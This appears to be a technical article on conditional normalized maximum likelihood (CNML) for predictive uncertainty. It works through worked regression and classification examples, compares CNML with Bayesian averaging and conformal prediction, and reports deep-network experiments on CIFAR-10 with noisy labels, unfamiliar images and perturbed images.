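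On 50 public regression datasets, Bibas found that the variant had a lower squared error than ridge regression on 48, though the median reduction was only 1%. The gain was larger in one test with a strong shift in the inputs, where models trained on red wines had to predict the acidity of white wines. The root-mean-square error was 0.73 for the variant and 0.99 for ridge regression. On three other datasets with shifts, the variant's error was 0.25% to 4% lower. These results support pulling predictions for distant inputs towards zero, which CNML itself does not do in linear regression.

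### Logistic regression and separable classes

In two-label logistic regression, the score is wᵀx + b. The refits have no closed form, but the answer is simple in one common case.

Two classes are linearly separable if some straight boundary has all of class 0 on one side and all of class 1 on the other. If w and b define such a boundary, multiplying both by a larger and larger number leaves it in place and pushes the probability of every correct label towards one. The log-likelihood can then get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, so no parameters are the best. *On functional logistic regression* (2018) describes this result, citing a theorem that Albert and Anderson published in 1984. According to *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018), a best fit exists only if the classes overlap. When they don't, CNML can still use the limit that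 the probabilities approach.

If the classes remain separable whichever label the new input gets, the refit with label 0 gives label 0 a probability of one in the limit, and the refit with label 1 does the same for label 1. Then Z = 2, Γ = log 2 = 0.69, and CNML gives each label exactly 0.5, however close the input is to one class and however many training examples there are. With at least as many features as training examples, CNML normally gives this result for every new input.

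### A one-dimensional example

The logistic regression example uses the same four inputs, with −2 and −1 in class 0 and 1 and 2 in class 1. The classes are separable, so the training fit is a step somewhere between −1 and 1 and gives class 1 a probability of one at every input from 1 upwards. Adding a new input x ≥ 0 with label 1 keeps the classes separable, so that refit gives label 1 a probability of one. CNML's prediction therefore depends only on the refit with label 0. The last column shows the 2007 rule of Rissanen and Roos, which weights each refit by the likelihood of all the labels.

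| x | Probability that the label-0 refit gives label 0 | CNML, class 1 | Whole-sequence weighting, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

For any new input between −1 and 1, the boundary can pass on either side, as with the point in the gap between the blue and orange dots, so CNML gives each class a probability of 0.5.

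At x = 3, a label of 0 puts a class 0 example beyond both examples of class 1, so no boundary can separate the classes any more. The best fit is a curve that rises gently, giving class 1 a probability of 0.15 at −2, 0.43 at 1 and 0.66 at 3. That leaves 0.34 for label 0 at x = 3, so Z is 1.34 and CNML gives class 1 a probability of 1/1.34, or 0.75.

As x increases further, a given positive slope w adds more to the loss of the refit with label 0, because the score at x, wx + b, grows with x. At x = 7.5 the best fit is exactly flat and gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 everywhere, the share of ones among the five labels. For larger x, the slope is negative. At x = 100, a slope of only −0.034 is enough to give label 0 a probability of 0.97 at the new input. The same model gives the four training inputs probabilities between 0.47 and 0.51, so it barely distinguishes the two classes there. CNML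 then gives class 1 a probability of 1/1.97, or 0.51.

Confidence rises at first because the new input moves out of the gap to where label 0 conflicts with the training data. It falls later because the model can easily fit label 0 at a distant input. That refit fits the training labels badly, but CNML doesn't penalize it for this. Whole-sequence weighting does, and its confidence stays at about 0.95 from x = 3 to x = 100. CNML's drop in confidence far from the data in this example therefore comes from comparing refits on the new label alone.

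More training data moves the drop in confidence to larger x but doesn't remove it. With 100 copies of each training example, the refit with label 0 keeps a steep upward slope at x = 100, and CNML gives class 1 a probability of almost one. At x = 10,000, the refit again fits the label 0, and CNML's probability for class 1 returns to 0.51.

### Zhou and Levine's illustration in two dimensions

Zhou and Levine drew heat maps of CNML's predictions for logistic regression on a plane, with two groups of points as training data. The predictions were close to uniform over most of the plane away from these points. For comparison, their slides show the model fitted to the training data alone, which makes confident predictions far from the points.

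The uncertain region is larger than in one dimension because a separating line can rotate as well as shift. Many lines at different angles can separate two distinct groups of dots, and these lines spread apart farther from the gap. A point far above or below the gap can lie on the blue side of one line and the orange side of another, so refitting with either label gives that label a probability of one.

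Zhou and Levine consider this too cautious for inputs where one would hope to extrapolate. They suggest keeping the parameters within some distance of the training fit, or adding a penalty on large weights to each refit, which turns CNML into CNMAP. In their heat maps, a stronger penalty made predictions away from the training points more confident.

But a penalty on the weights has little effect for very distant inputs. In the one-dimensional example, CNML still gives 0.51 for x = 100 with w² added to the log-loss, because a slope of −0.034 incurs almost no penalty. Approximations can also behave differently for distant inputs. Bibas applied an approximate formula for single-layer classifiers to two features of the Iris flower data, and Γ was low in corners without training examples if those corners were far from the boundary.

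### Why Γ is not a measure of distance

Γ measures how much a single new label could change the model's prediction at x, so it often increases with distance from the training data. How it increases depends on the model class.

On the four training examples above, CNML gives each label a probability of 0.5 in the gap, whether it uses logistic regression or Fogel and Feder's barrier model from the previous section. At x = 3, the barrier model's best refit with label 0 keeps the barrier in the gap and gives label 0 a probability of 1/3, its share of the three labels on the right. CNML therefore gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, as it does with logistic regression. At x = 100, CNML still gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 with the barrier model, but only 0.51 with logistic regression.

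In the barrier model, Γ is therefore 0.69 in the gap, where it also peaked in the simulations, and only 0.29 at x = 100. With 20 examples on each side instead of two, Γ would be about 0.05 at x = 100, so CNML would give a confident prediction for an input far outside the training data.

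## What the regret guarantee promises, and how other guarantees differ

CNML guarantees a regret of exactly Γ for every training set, new input and label. Fogel and Feder call this the individual setting because it treats each data point as a fixed value, not a draw from a distribution. Learning theory usually assumes more about how the data are generated. In the stochastic setting, some model in the class generates the labels. In the misspecified setting, a single source generates the training and test examples, but the class need not contain it. OOD inputs can violate both assumptions. The individual setting makes neither assumption, which is the main theoretical argument for using CNML on unfamiliar inputs.

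### A small regret can go with a large loss

In the barrier model with ten training examples at each of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the examples on the left are in class 0 and those on the right are in class 1. At x = 100, CNML gives class 1 a probability of 21/22, or 0.95, and Γ is 0.05. If the labels change back somewhere beyond 2, so that every input near 100 belongs to class 0, CNML is 95% confident and wrong on all of these inputs, with a log-loss of 3.09 on each. The model refitted with the correct label has a log-loss of 3.04, because 20 of the 21 examples on that side are in class 1. The regret is the difference between the two losses, 0.05, which equals Γ as guaranteed.

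So the guarantee doesn't imply accuracy or calibration. CNML can also be far too cautious, as it was in linear regression. When Γ is close to log k, the guarantee is barely better than that of a uniform guess, which has a regret of at most log k on any input.

CNML's uncertainty is principled in the sense that Γ measures, without assumptions about the data, CNML's regret relative to a model from the class that was fitted with the answer. This doesn't guarantee that predictions made with 95% confidence will be right 95% of the time.

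### The choice of benchmark

The benchmark has to fit both the training data and the new label, because otherwise a uniform guess could be the best prediction however much data there was. But Fogel and Feder, who proposed this solution, say the comparison may be "unfair". The learner's prediction can depend on which of the n + 1 examples is the test, while the benchmark is fitted without that information. This favours the learner, so a small regret is less impressive than it looks. In the example at x = 100, the benchmark gives the correct label a probability of only 1/21. Fogel and Feder also worry that the criterion depends too much on the particular input.

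Their alternative is to let every example take a turn as the test. Write N = n + 1 for the total number of examples, and θ* for the model that best fits all of them. The leave-one-out regret of a prediction rule q is

(1/N) Σₜ [ log p_θ*(yₜ|xₜ) − log q(yₜ|xₜ; the other N − 1 examples) ]

The benchmark is now fitted to N examples and scored on the same N, so no test point is left out of the fit. Ties between equally good fits no longer matter either, because only the total likelihood counts. The best rule has the lowest regret on the worst possible sequence of N labels.

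In 2018 Fogel and Feder could not find this rule, but they gave two upper bounds on its regret. For the first, they put the examples in a fixed order and used NML for the whole sequence to predict each label from the earlier ones. This works if all the inputs are different, and the regret is the logarithm of the NML total, divided by N. For the second, they applied CNML to each left-out example. This bound is the average of Γ over the N problems, for the worst sequence of labels. For 100 coin tosses, the NML bound is about 0.026 and the CNML bound is 0.010.

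### What the 2025 paper adds

In *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, Fogel and Feder (2025) derived the leading term of the best possible regret for several classes. For a die with k faces, it is (k − 1)/N. CNML for a die is the add-one rule, which achieves this leading term, so CNML is also close to optimal by the new criterion in this case.

If the rolls are random draws from one die, the best possible regret is half as large, (k − 1)/(2N). The difference arises because leaving out an example always lowers its label's share of the remaining data. Suppose 60 of 100 coin tosses are ones. When a one is left out, ones make up 59/99 of the remaining tosses, or 0.596. When a zero is left out, zeros make up 39/99, or 0.394. These two shares add up to only 0.99. With random draws, the observed shares are usually further from the true probabilities, but the errors go in both directions and mostly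 cancel.

The paper also covers classes in which each model sorts the inputs into two groups and gives each group its own label probabilities. The size of such a class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can sort in every possible way. If the inputs are all different, some rule has a leave-one-out regret of about (d log N)/N, and for some classes no rule does better. A finite VC dimension is the classical condition for learning from random examples, so every class that meets it is also learnable under the leave-one-out criterion, without any assumption about how the labels arise.

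A different rule from CNML achieves this by averaging over all the possible ways of sorting the inputs, with more weight on those that predicted the earlier labels well. CNML itself can fail on a simple class in which each model gives label 1 to exactly one number between 0 and 1 and label 0 to every other number. Suppose all the training labels are 0. Refitting with label 1 gives the model whose special number is the new input, and refitting with label 0 gives a model whose special number isn't in the data. Both fit perfectly, so CNML gives each label probability 0.5 and its regret stays at log 2, however many training labels there are. Whole-sequence weighting has the same problem, since neither refit loses anything on the old data.

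With a sharp barrier, where every input to the left has label 0 and every input to the right has label 1, only the two examples next to the barrier are ambiguous when left out. CNML gives each label probability 1/2 on those two examples and gives the correct label probability 1 on the rest, so its average regret is at most (2 log 2)/N. In the class with the special number, every example is ambiguous when left out, so averaging doesn't reduce the regret.

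A simple rule does better for that class. If the observed labels are all 0, it gives label 1 a probability of 1/N. If one of them is 1, it assigns label 0 to every other input with certainty. With N = 1,000, the rule's leave-one-out regret is 0.001 if all the labels are 0 and 0.007 if one of them is 1, whereas CNML's is 0.69 when all the labels are 0.

Whether this counts against CNML depends on which inputs matter. On the single example labelled 1, the better rule has a log-loss of 6.9, while CNML has a log-loss of 0.69. The leave-one-out criterion divides that large loss by 1,000. Someone worried about one strange input may not want to shrink its loss this way, and by switching to this criterion they would also lose the guarantee for each separate input.

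### A better benchmark when all data share a source

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, reached the CNML formula by asking instead how close a prediction can come, on average, to the best single model in the class. That model is a more natural benchmark than the refitted model, which changes with the label. They proved that if all n + 1 examples are independent draws from one source, CNML's expected log-loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most the average of Γ, even if no model in the class is correct.

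The model fitted to any n + 1 examples has an average loss on them no higher than the best single model's. Because the examples are interchangeable, the fitted model's expected loss on the new example equals its expected average loss over all n + 1, so it is no higher than the best single model's expected loss. CNML's loss on the new example is always Γ more than the fitted model's.

Predictions that must belong to the class have no such protection when the class is wrong. Suppose the class contains only Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, but the data have a standard deviation of 10. With 100 observations, the expected log-losses are:

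| Prediction | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|
| Training fit | 51.4 |
| Best single model in the class | 50.9 |
| CNML | 50.4 |
| Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation | 3.7 |

The training fit's gap to the best model is 0.5 here and grows without limit as the data become more spread out. CNML's gap cannot exceed log(1 + 1/n), which is 0.01 here. CNML actually beats the best model in this example, because its standard deviation is 1.01, which no model in the class can have. But it is still far worse than the correct Gaussian, because the guarantee only compares it with models in the class.

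For logistic regression the advantage can be large. For inputs of length at most R and weight vectors of length at most B, Mourtada and Gaïffas show that a penalized variant of CNML has an excess loss of order (d + B²R²)/n. They cite an earlier result that no method that outputs a single logistic model can in general do better than the smaller of BR/√n and d·e^(BR)/n. With d = 10, BR = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the excess loss is 0.011 for the penalized variant and at least 0.1 for methods that output a single logistic model.

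This may be the strongest theoretical case for CNML, but it requires the test example to come from the same source as the training data. For an OOD input, only the guarantee relative to the refitted model still holds.

### Bayesian averaging

If the labels really come from a model drawn from the prior, no other prediction has a lower expected log-loss than the Bayesian average.

A forecaster without a trustworthy prior can choose one that protects against the worst model in the class. In the stochastic setting, this is the capacity-achieving prior, described in Fogel and Feder's 2018 paper. It maximizes the mutual information between the model and the new label, given the training labels. (Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.) Averaging with this prior minimizes the worst-case expected regret against the true model, provided that the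 true model is in the class. The prior is hard to find. According to Fogel and Feder's 2025 paper, it has no known closed form even for dice.

In *Universal Batch Learning Under The Misspecification Setting*, Vituri and Feder (2024) dropped the requirement that the true model belong to the class. The best prediction is then an average over all the sources that might have produced the data, including those outside the class. They found that the regret still depends almost entirely on the size of the class. In one calculation, the class contained coins with a bias between 1/4 and 3/4, and N was 1,000. The minimax regret was 0.000490 when the true coin came from the class and 0.000491 when it could be any coin.

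Like CNML's guarantee, this one doesn't measure how good the class is. If the true coin comes up 1 99% of the time, the best coin in that class has an average log-loss of 0.30, compared with 0.06 for the true coin.

Bayes averages over models, whereas CNML picks the best-fitting model separately for each label. The difference matters when only a few models fit a label. Suppose exactly one of a million possible inputs has label 1, and the first 1,000 inputs had label 0. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes gives label 1 at a new input a probability of 1/999,000. CNML gives it 1/2, because for either label at least one model fits all the data perfectly. If the new label is 0, the log-loss is 0.000001 for Bayes and 0.69 for CNML. If it is 1, the log-loss is 13.8 for Bayes and still 0.69 for CNML. Bayes therefore does much better on an ordinary input, but much worse if someone chose the input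 because it is the exception.

A flexible class often contains a model that supports any given label, so taking a maximum over the class provides little information. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, also use a maximum where Bayes uses an average. They rate each possible prediction at x by the likelihood of the best-fitting model that makes it, relative to the best fit overall. These ratings don't have to sum to one, so contradictory predictions can all be fully plausible. In the same situation, CNML gives an even split, which is indistinguishable from the prediction for a fair coin unless one also reports Γ. To make their method practical for deep networks, Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can fit any one training example without affecting its fit to the others. If this also held for new inputs, CNML would be uniform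 everywhere.

### Full conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, returns a set of labels instead of probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) presents it as a way to add uncertainty to a prediction method that already works. The "full" version begins just as CNML does, with one refit for each candidate label y:

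1. Add (x, y) to the training data and refit the model.
2. Give each of the n + 1 examples a score for how badly the refitted model fits it, such as its log-loss.
3. Keep y in the set unless the new example's score is among the highest, where the cutoff depends on a chosen error rate α.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) gives the standard proof. When y is the true label, the new example is one of n + 1 exchangeable examples, so its score is equally likely to have any rank. With α = 0.05, the score falls beyond the cutoff at most 5% of the time.

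This proof holds however poor the model is, because conformal prediction compares how well each refit model fits the new example with how well it fits the others. A poor model makes conformal sets larger but doesn't invalidate them. CNML uses only the probability of the new label, so its output doesn't reflect whether the model fits all the other examples just as badly.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the coverage is an average over training sets and test points. A method with 95% coverage overall can be wrong every time on some rare kind of input. With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 training examples, conformal prediction also returns every label. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the full version generally requires a lot of computation. The reason is the same as for CNML.

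OOD inputs break exchangeability, and so can deliberately choosing which inputs to examine. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) notes that the conformal guarantee no longer applies when an algorithm actively selects its data, but reports that conformal sets could still improve coverage in practice.

### The three methods on one example

The barrier data from the start of this section show how the methods differ. Suppose the Bayesian prior is flat over barriers between −2 and 2 and over the label probability on each side, and conformal prediction uses log-loss as its score with α = 0.05.

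| Method | At x = 0.5, in the gap | At x = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CNML | class 1 with probability 0.50 | class 1 with probability 0.95 |
| Bayesian averaging | class 1 with probability 0.73 | class 1 with probability 0.95 |
| Full conformal prediction | both classes | class 1 only |

In the gap, Bayes favours class 1 because three quarters of the possible barrier positions lie to the left of 0.5. This proportion doesn't affect CNML or conformal prediction, since a barrier on either side fits perfectly. At x = 100, all three methods favour class 1, and conformal prediction rejects class 0 because the new example would have the worst score of the 41. If the labels change back beyond 2, all three methods are wrong because no model in the class has a second barrier. None of the three guarantees protects against this error.

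| | CNML | Bayesian averaging | Full conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | a model class, but nothing about the data | a prior, and labels from a model in the class | exchangeable examples |
| Returns | probabilities | probabilities | a set of labels |
| Guarantees | regret of Γ against the refitted model, on every input | lowest expected loss under the prior, or lowest worst-case expected regret with the capacity-achieving prior | true label in the set with probability at least 1 − α, on average |
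| Doesn't guarantee | accuracy, calibration or a low loss | calibration if the prior or the class is wrong | coverage on a particular input or after a shift, or a small set |

Bayesian averaging makes the most sense when the prior reflects real knowledge. It can then give useful predictions where the data provide no information, as it does in the gap if all barrier positions really are equally likely.

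Conformal prediction suits a steady stream of similar cases that need a known error rate. A hospital that screens the same population every year could use it to build 95% prediction sets from a model that nobody believes is correct, and at most about 5% of the sets would miss the true label.

CNML is most attractive when the test input may be unlike anything in the training data, and nobody can say how it was chosen or supply a prior they trust. If the class contains a good model for both the old data and the new input, and refitting finds it, CNML's loss will also be small when Γ is small. If several such models disagree about the input, CNML divides probability among their predictions without requiring an estimate of how probable each model is.

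## Refitting a deep network for every label

Computing CNML for a deep network means training the network again for every label, because no exact formula can replace the refits as the leverage formula does in linear regression. Each refit also takes far more compute than in a small logistic regression, where it finishes in a fraction of a second. The result can still be useless, because a large network can learn almost any label for a single new input.

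### The cost of the refits

The exact rule requires k training runs for each test input, each on all n + 1 examples. In linear regression, the matrix XᵀX and the training fit contain everything the refits use. A deep network has no such exact summary, so a deployed CNML classifier would have to keep every training example, whereas most classifiers don't need their training data once training ends. Zhou and Levine say that a single prediction can take hours with a large network, and that even one extra epoch (a pass through the training set) is too slow when decisions have to be made in real time.

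Starting each refit from θ̂ instead of from scratch saves time. In *Deep pNML*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) did this for a network they had trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images. They continued training for 10 epochs per label, or 100 epochs per test image with ten labels. Two test images therefore needed as many passes through the data as the original training, and the full test set of 10,000 images needed 5,000 times as many. Each pass took less computation because they updated only the last layers, but the total would still be too much for most applications.

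### A network that can fit any label

Faster hardware would not solve the other problem, which is that a deep network can fit almost any label. In one experiment, Bibas and colleagues trained a network to 100% accuracy on 50,000 images with random labels. A network that can do this can usually memorize one more label. If every refit gives its own label a probability near one, Z is close to k, and CNML returns nearly 1/k for every label, whether or not the input is familiar. Bibas calls this richness of the model class one of the main problems in applying the rule to deep networks.

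Suppose that a toy network, after training, gives a new input x a score of 3 for class 1, which is a probability of 0.95. The network also has a spare weight, a, which is zero after training. Changing a shifts the score at x without changing the prediction for any training example. Refitting with x labelled as class 0 can then push a towards minus infinity, and refitting with x labelled as class 1 can push it towards plus infinity. Each refit gives its own label a probability of one in the limit, so CNML gives each class a probability of 0.5. The result would be the same if x were almost identical to a thousand training examples of class 1, provided that a still affected only the score at x.

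Real networks don't have a weight reserved for each possible input, but some combination of small changes to their millions of weights may have much the same effect.

### When several refits are equally good

The definition of CNML is ambiguous when several models fit the n + 1 examples equally well but disagree about x. This can easily happen with a deep network because its log-loss is non-convex, with many separate low points, and different training runs can end in different ones.

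Suppose one model has a likelihood of 0.5 on the training labels and gives the proposed label a probability of 0.4, while another has 0.25 and 0.8. Both products are 0.2, so the models are tied. Zhou and Levine propose choosing the model that gives the proposed label the higher probability, here 0.8. Fogel and Feder suggest averaging the tied models, which would give 0.6. Zhou and Levine's choice fits the minimax reasoning better because it guarantees that the regret against every tied model is at most Γ, which averaging does not. The regret against the chosen model is Γ, and the regret against the other tied models is no higher because they give the label less probability.

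If a network can give all n + 1 labels a probability of one, the tie-break has no effect, because every tied model must also give the query's candidate label a probability of one. The ambiguity that matters in practice comes from training that stops before it reaches a true optimum.

Zhou and Levine saw this when they refitted a network for handwritten digits, training all its layers for five epochs per label. The probability of the proposed label sometimes swung up and down substantially during a refit, when it should have risen. They attribute this to the random batches of examples used in training. Their basic version recorded the probability at the end of the fifth epoch. They also tried recording the highest value reached during that epoch, as a rough form of the tie-break. This made predictions more cautious and improved log-loss and calibration on strongly rotated digits. However,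 the highest value in a fluctuating series is partly due to chance, so this version can raise Γ without finding a better fit.

### Restricting the refits

If unrestricted refits can fit anything, the natural remedy is to restrict them. The same problem arises in MDL theory when the NML total is infinite. According to *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026), the usual substitutes for NML then restrict it, condition on part of the data, or weight the parameters differently.

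**A penalty or prior.** CNMAP adds the logarithm of a prior to the refit:

θ̂_y = argmax_θ [ log p_θ(y|x) + Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) + log π(θ) ]

Here π(θ) is the prior density of the parameters. A Gaussian prior centred on zero amounts to a penalty on squared weights. CNMAP then records p_θ̂_y(y|x) for each label and divides by the sum, as in CNML.

Zhou and Levine treat "luckiness NML" as another name for the version of this idea that covers whole sequences. Bibas uses "luckiness" for a rule that applies the weighting twice, first to help choose the model in each refit and then to multiply the probability that this model gives its label. This is the variant that pulled distant predictions towards zero in linear regression. Suppose the refit with label A gives A a probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 1. The refit with label B gives B a probability of 0.8, but it needs large parameters and has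 a weight of 0.25. CNMAP gives A a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. The luckiness rule multiplies B's 0.8 by 0.25 to get 0.2, so A's probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82.

CNMAP's regret against the penalized refit is 0.53 whichever label is true, while the luckiness rule's is 0.10 if A is true and 1.48 if B is true. The luckiness rule minimizes worst-case regret only after discounting the benchmark by its weight, so it allows large regret on labels that require implausible parameters.

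Raising λ, Fogel and Feder's weight on the training data, above CNML's value of 1 also restricts the refits and moves the rule towards the training fit.

This works only when fitting the new label would worsen the fit to the old data, as with coin tosses. The toy network can fit both because changing *a* doesn't affect the training likelihood, so every λ above zero gives the same 0.5. As λ grows, the result approaches the training fit only if a single model fits the training data best.

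**A limit on the size of the weights.** Linear regression with more weights than training examples has a similar problem. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and unless x is a linear combination of the training inputs, some of them also fit whatever label x is given, so Z is infinite. *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2021) covers this case for the minimum-norm fit, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data perfectly. Bibas's thesis gives the full construction, which excludes every weight vector longer than this one from the class.

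Suppose that the only training example has features (1, 0) and label 1. The minimum-norm fit has weights (1, 0) and length 1. At a new input (1, 0.1), it predicts 1. Fitting a label of 2 there as well would require weights of (1, 10), ten times the permitted length. At (0, 1), the minimum-norm fit predicts 0, and fitting a label of 1 would require weights of (1, 1), with a length of 1.41. The limit therefore restricts the refit much more severely at (1, 0.1), which points in nearly the same direction as the training input. In general, the squared length needed to fit label y exactly exceeds that of the minimum-norm fit by

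(y − ŷ)² / ‖x⊥‖²

where x⊥ is the part of x that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. The minimum-norm fit is the only permitted model that fits the training data perfectly, so its prediction at x is the label to which CNML gives the highest density.

With this limit, a larger model can have a smaller Γ. Bibas fitted sums of cosine waves to eight points, and Γ was larger with 10 waves than with 20 or 50. The minimum-norm fit with 10 waves had a norm of 295,552, so the limit was so loose that it hardly restricted anything. The fits with 20 and 50 waves had norms of 0.15 and 0.04. On public regression datasets, Γ peaked when the number of features equalled the number of training examples, then fell as the training set shrank further. Test log-loss followed the same pattern.

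The number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether CNML is informative. But this limit is hard to apply to deep networks, where finding the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly is a non-convex problem.

Zhou and Levine also suggest keeping the refit close to the training fit θ̂ by allowing only parameters within some distance of it. A softer version adds a penalty that grows with that distance. Running only a few training steps from θ̂ also keeps the parameters close to it, and updating only a few layers leaves all the other weights unchanged.

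### What remains of the minimax claim

In the toy network, these restrictions lead to the following predictions:

| Restriction on the spare weight a | CNML, class 1 | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Penalty of 0.05a² | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of 0.5a² | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Ten gradient steps of size 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Fixed at zero | 0.95 | 0 |

Every row has the smallest possible worst-case regret against its own benchmark, because the equalizer argument works for any fixed way of turning a dataset into a model. In the top row, the benchmark is a model that can fit either label, so the optimal prediction gives the two labels equal probability. In the bottom row, the benchmark is the training fit, so the optimal prediction is the same as the training fit's. It has zero regret but is just as overconfident as the model that CNML was supposed to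 improve on.

The minimax theorem therefore doesn't determine how strong the restriction should be, only how to predict once a benchmark is chosen. For deep networks, the choice of benchmark accounts for most of the difference between a uniform prediction and a confident one. Comparing Γ across restrictions doesn't help with this choice, because a class with a single model always has the smallest Γ.

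A designer can tune the restriction on held-out data, but those data normally come from the same source as the training set, so they can't be used to determine how far a refit should move on an unfamiliar input. This weakens the main argument for CNML on OOD inputs. The regret guarantee still holds for every input, but what it guarantees depends on a restriction tuned on familiar ones.

With a penalty, every refit still gives its own label at least as much probability as the training fit does, provided that all the fits use the same penalty and each refit reaches its true optimum. CNML's log-loss then exceeds that of the penalized training fit by at most Γ. Neither result is guaranteed if a refit stops after a few noisy steps, as the swings in Zhou and Levine's experiment suggest.

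### The first results on images

*Deep pNML* was the first test of CNML on deep networks, and its restrictions were few layers and few epochs. The procedure had three steps:

1. Train the network on the n training examples to obtain θ̂.
2. For each label y, add (x, y) to the training set, continue training from θ̂ for a few epochs, and record the probability that the result gives y.
3. Divide the recorded probabilities by their sum.

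The main experiment used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The refits updated 37,504 weights near the output for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, one hundredth of the original training's starting rate. In ordinary training with batches of 128, the new image would be in only one of the 391 batches in each epoch and so contribute directly to 10 of about 3,900 steps, further limiting how far it could move the network.

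Bibas and colleagues use base-10 logarithms in their plots, and the numbers in their tables fit the same base. A uniform guess among ten labels then has a log-loss of 1, which is also the maximum of Γ. (Multiplying by 2.3 converts these values to natural logarithms.) The results for the 10,000 test images were:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean log-loss | Standard deviation of log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
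| Training fit | 91.83% | 0.194 | 0.822 |
| CNML | 91.84% | 0.167 | 0.314 |
| Model refitted with the true label | 98.75% | 0.027 | 0.231 |

CNML reduced the mean log-loss by 14% and the standard deviation by 62%. It made almost the same number of mistakes as the training fit but was less confident in the worst of them. Bibas and colleagues describe Γ as a kind of insurance, since CNML gives up a little on every image to avoid a few very large losses.

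The mean Γ was 0.167 − 0.027 = 0.14, so a typical Z was about 1.4 out of a possible 10. The restricted refits could not fit every label, and the prediction was far from uniform. This result answers the objection that CNML must be useless for deep networks, but only for this training procedure.

Γ also separated easy images from hard ones. For the roughly 70% of test images with Γ below 0.23, CNML's accuracy was 99%, and the training fit did about equally well on them. Bibas and colleagues don't report how accurate the training fit was on the 70% of images where its own top probability was highest. That comparison would show whether Γ adds anything to an ordinary confidence score. They also left out temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant to make predictions less confident and takes very little compute. It might produce part of the same improvement in log-loss.

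### Random training labels

In the next experiment, Bibas and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. They trained a wider network without regularization until it fitted every label, including the random ones. For each refit, they then trained the last layers for 6 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Chance that a training label is random | Training fit, log-loss | CNML, log-loss | Mean Γ |
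|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 2.63 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 3.67 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 5.49 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 6.29 | 1.28 | 0.89 |

Accuracy fell from about 84% with clean labels to 9% with fully random labels, and CNML was at most two percentage points more accurate than the training fit. Its log-loss was far lower, because the training fit remained confident even when it had learned nothing that applied to new images. But with 80% or more random labels, CNML also did worse than a uniform guess, which has a log-loss of 1.

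Γ rose sharply when a fifth of the labels were made random, so it can show that something is wrong with the training set without needing test labels. But it was almost flat once 40% or more of the labels were random, so it doesn't show how much of the training set is noise.

In the first row, with clean labels, the mean Γ was 0.49, which corresponds to a Z of about 3.1. The main experiment had a Z of about 1.4 on the same dataset. The networks, regularization and learning rates all differed, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. But a given value of Γ has no fixed meaning across training recipes, so a threshold chosen for one network may be useless for another.

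### Unfamiliar and perturbed images

To test OOD inputs, Bibas and colleagues used the network from the main experiment. They compared the scores of its 10,000 familiar test images with those of 100 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset and 100 images of random noise. They measured the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their score histograms, averaged over both directions. A larger value means less overlap.

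| Score | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | 2.95 | 3.58 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The training fit's top probability, a common baseline, scored 0.79 on noise. By a second measure of separation, Γ scored 0.54 on house numbers and 0.66 on noise, while the gap between the top two probabilities scored about 0.16 on both. In the histograms, familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped almost entirely on the two baseline scores but not on Γ.

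These differences are large, but they come from only 200 unfamiliar images from two sources, and random noise is an easy case. A divergence between histograms also depends on the choice of bins, especially when each group has only 100 images. Bibas and colleagues give no AUROC, so their results are hard to compare with those of other OOD detectors. The experiment is a promising pilot, and it is probably small because the refits take so much computation.

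Bibas and colleagues also tested 500 images with small deliberate perturbations. They computed how each pixel affects the log-loss of the true label, then shifted every pixel by a fixed amount ε, on a scale from −1 to 1, in the direction that increases the loss. They designed the perturbations on a different network from the one they tested.

| ε | Accuracy, CNML | Accuracy, refit with true label | Log-loss, training fit | Log-loss, CNML | Mean Γ |
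|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 99% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 87% | 96% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.005 | 77% | 92% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 69% | 86% | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 53% | 3.22 | 1.72 | 0.33 |

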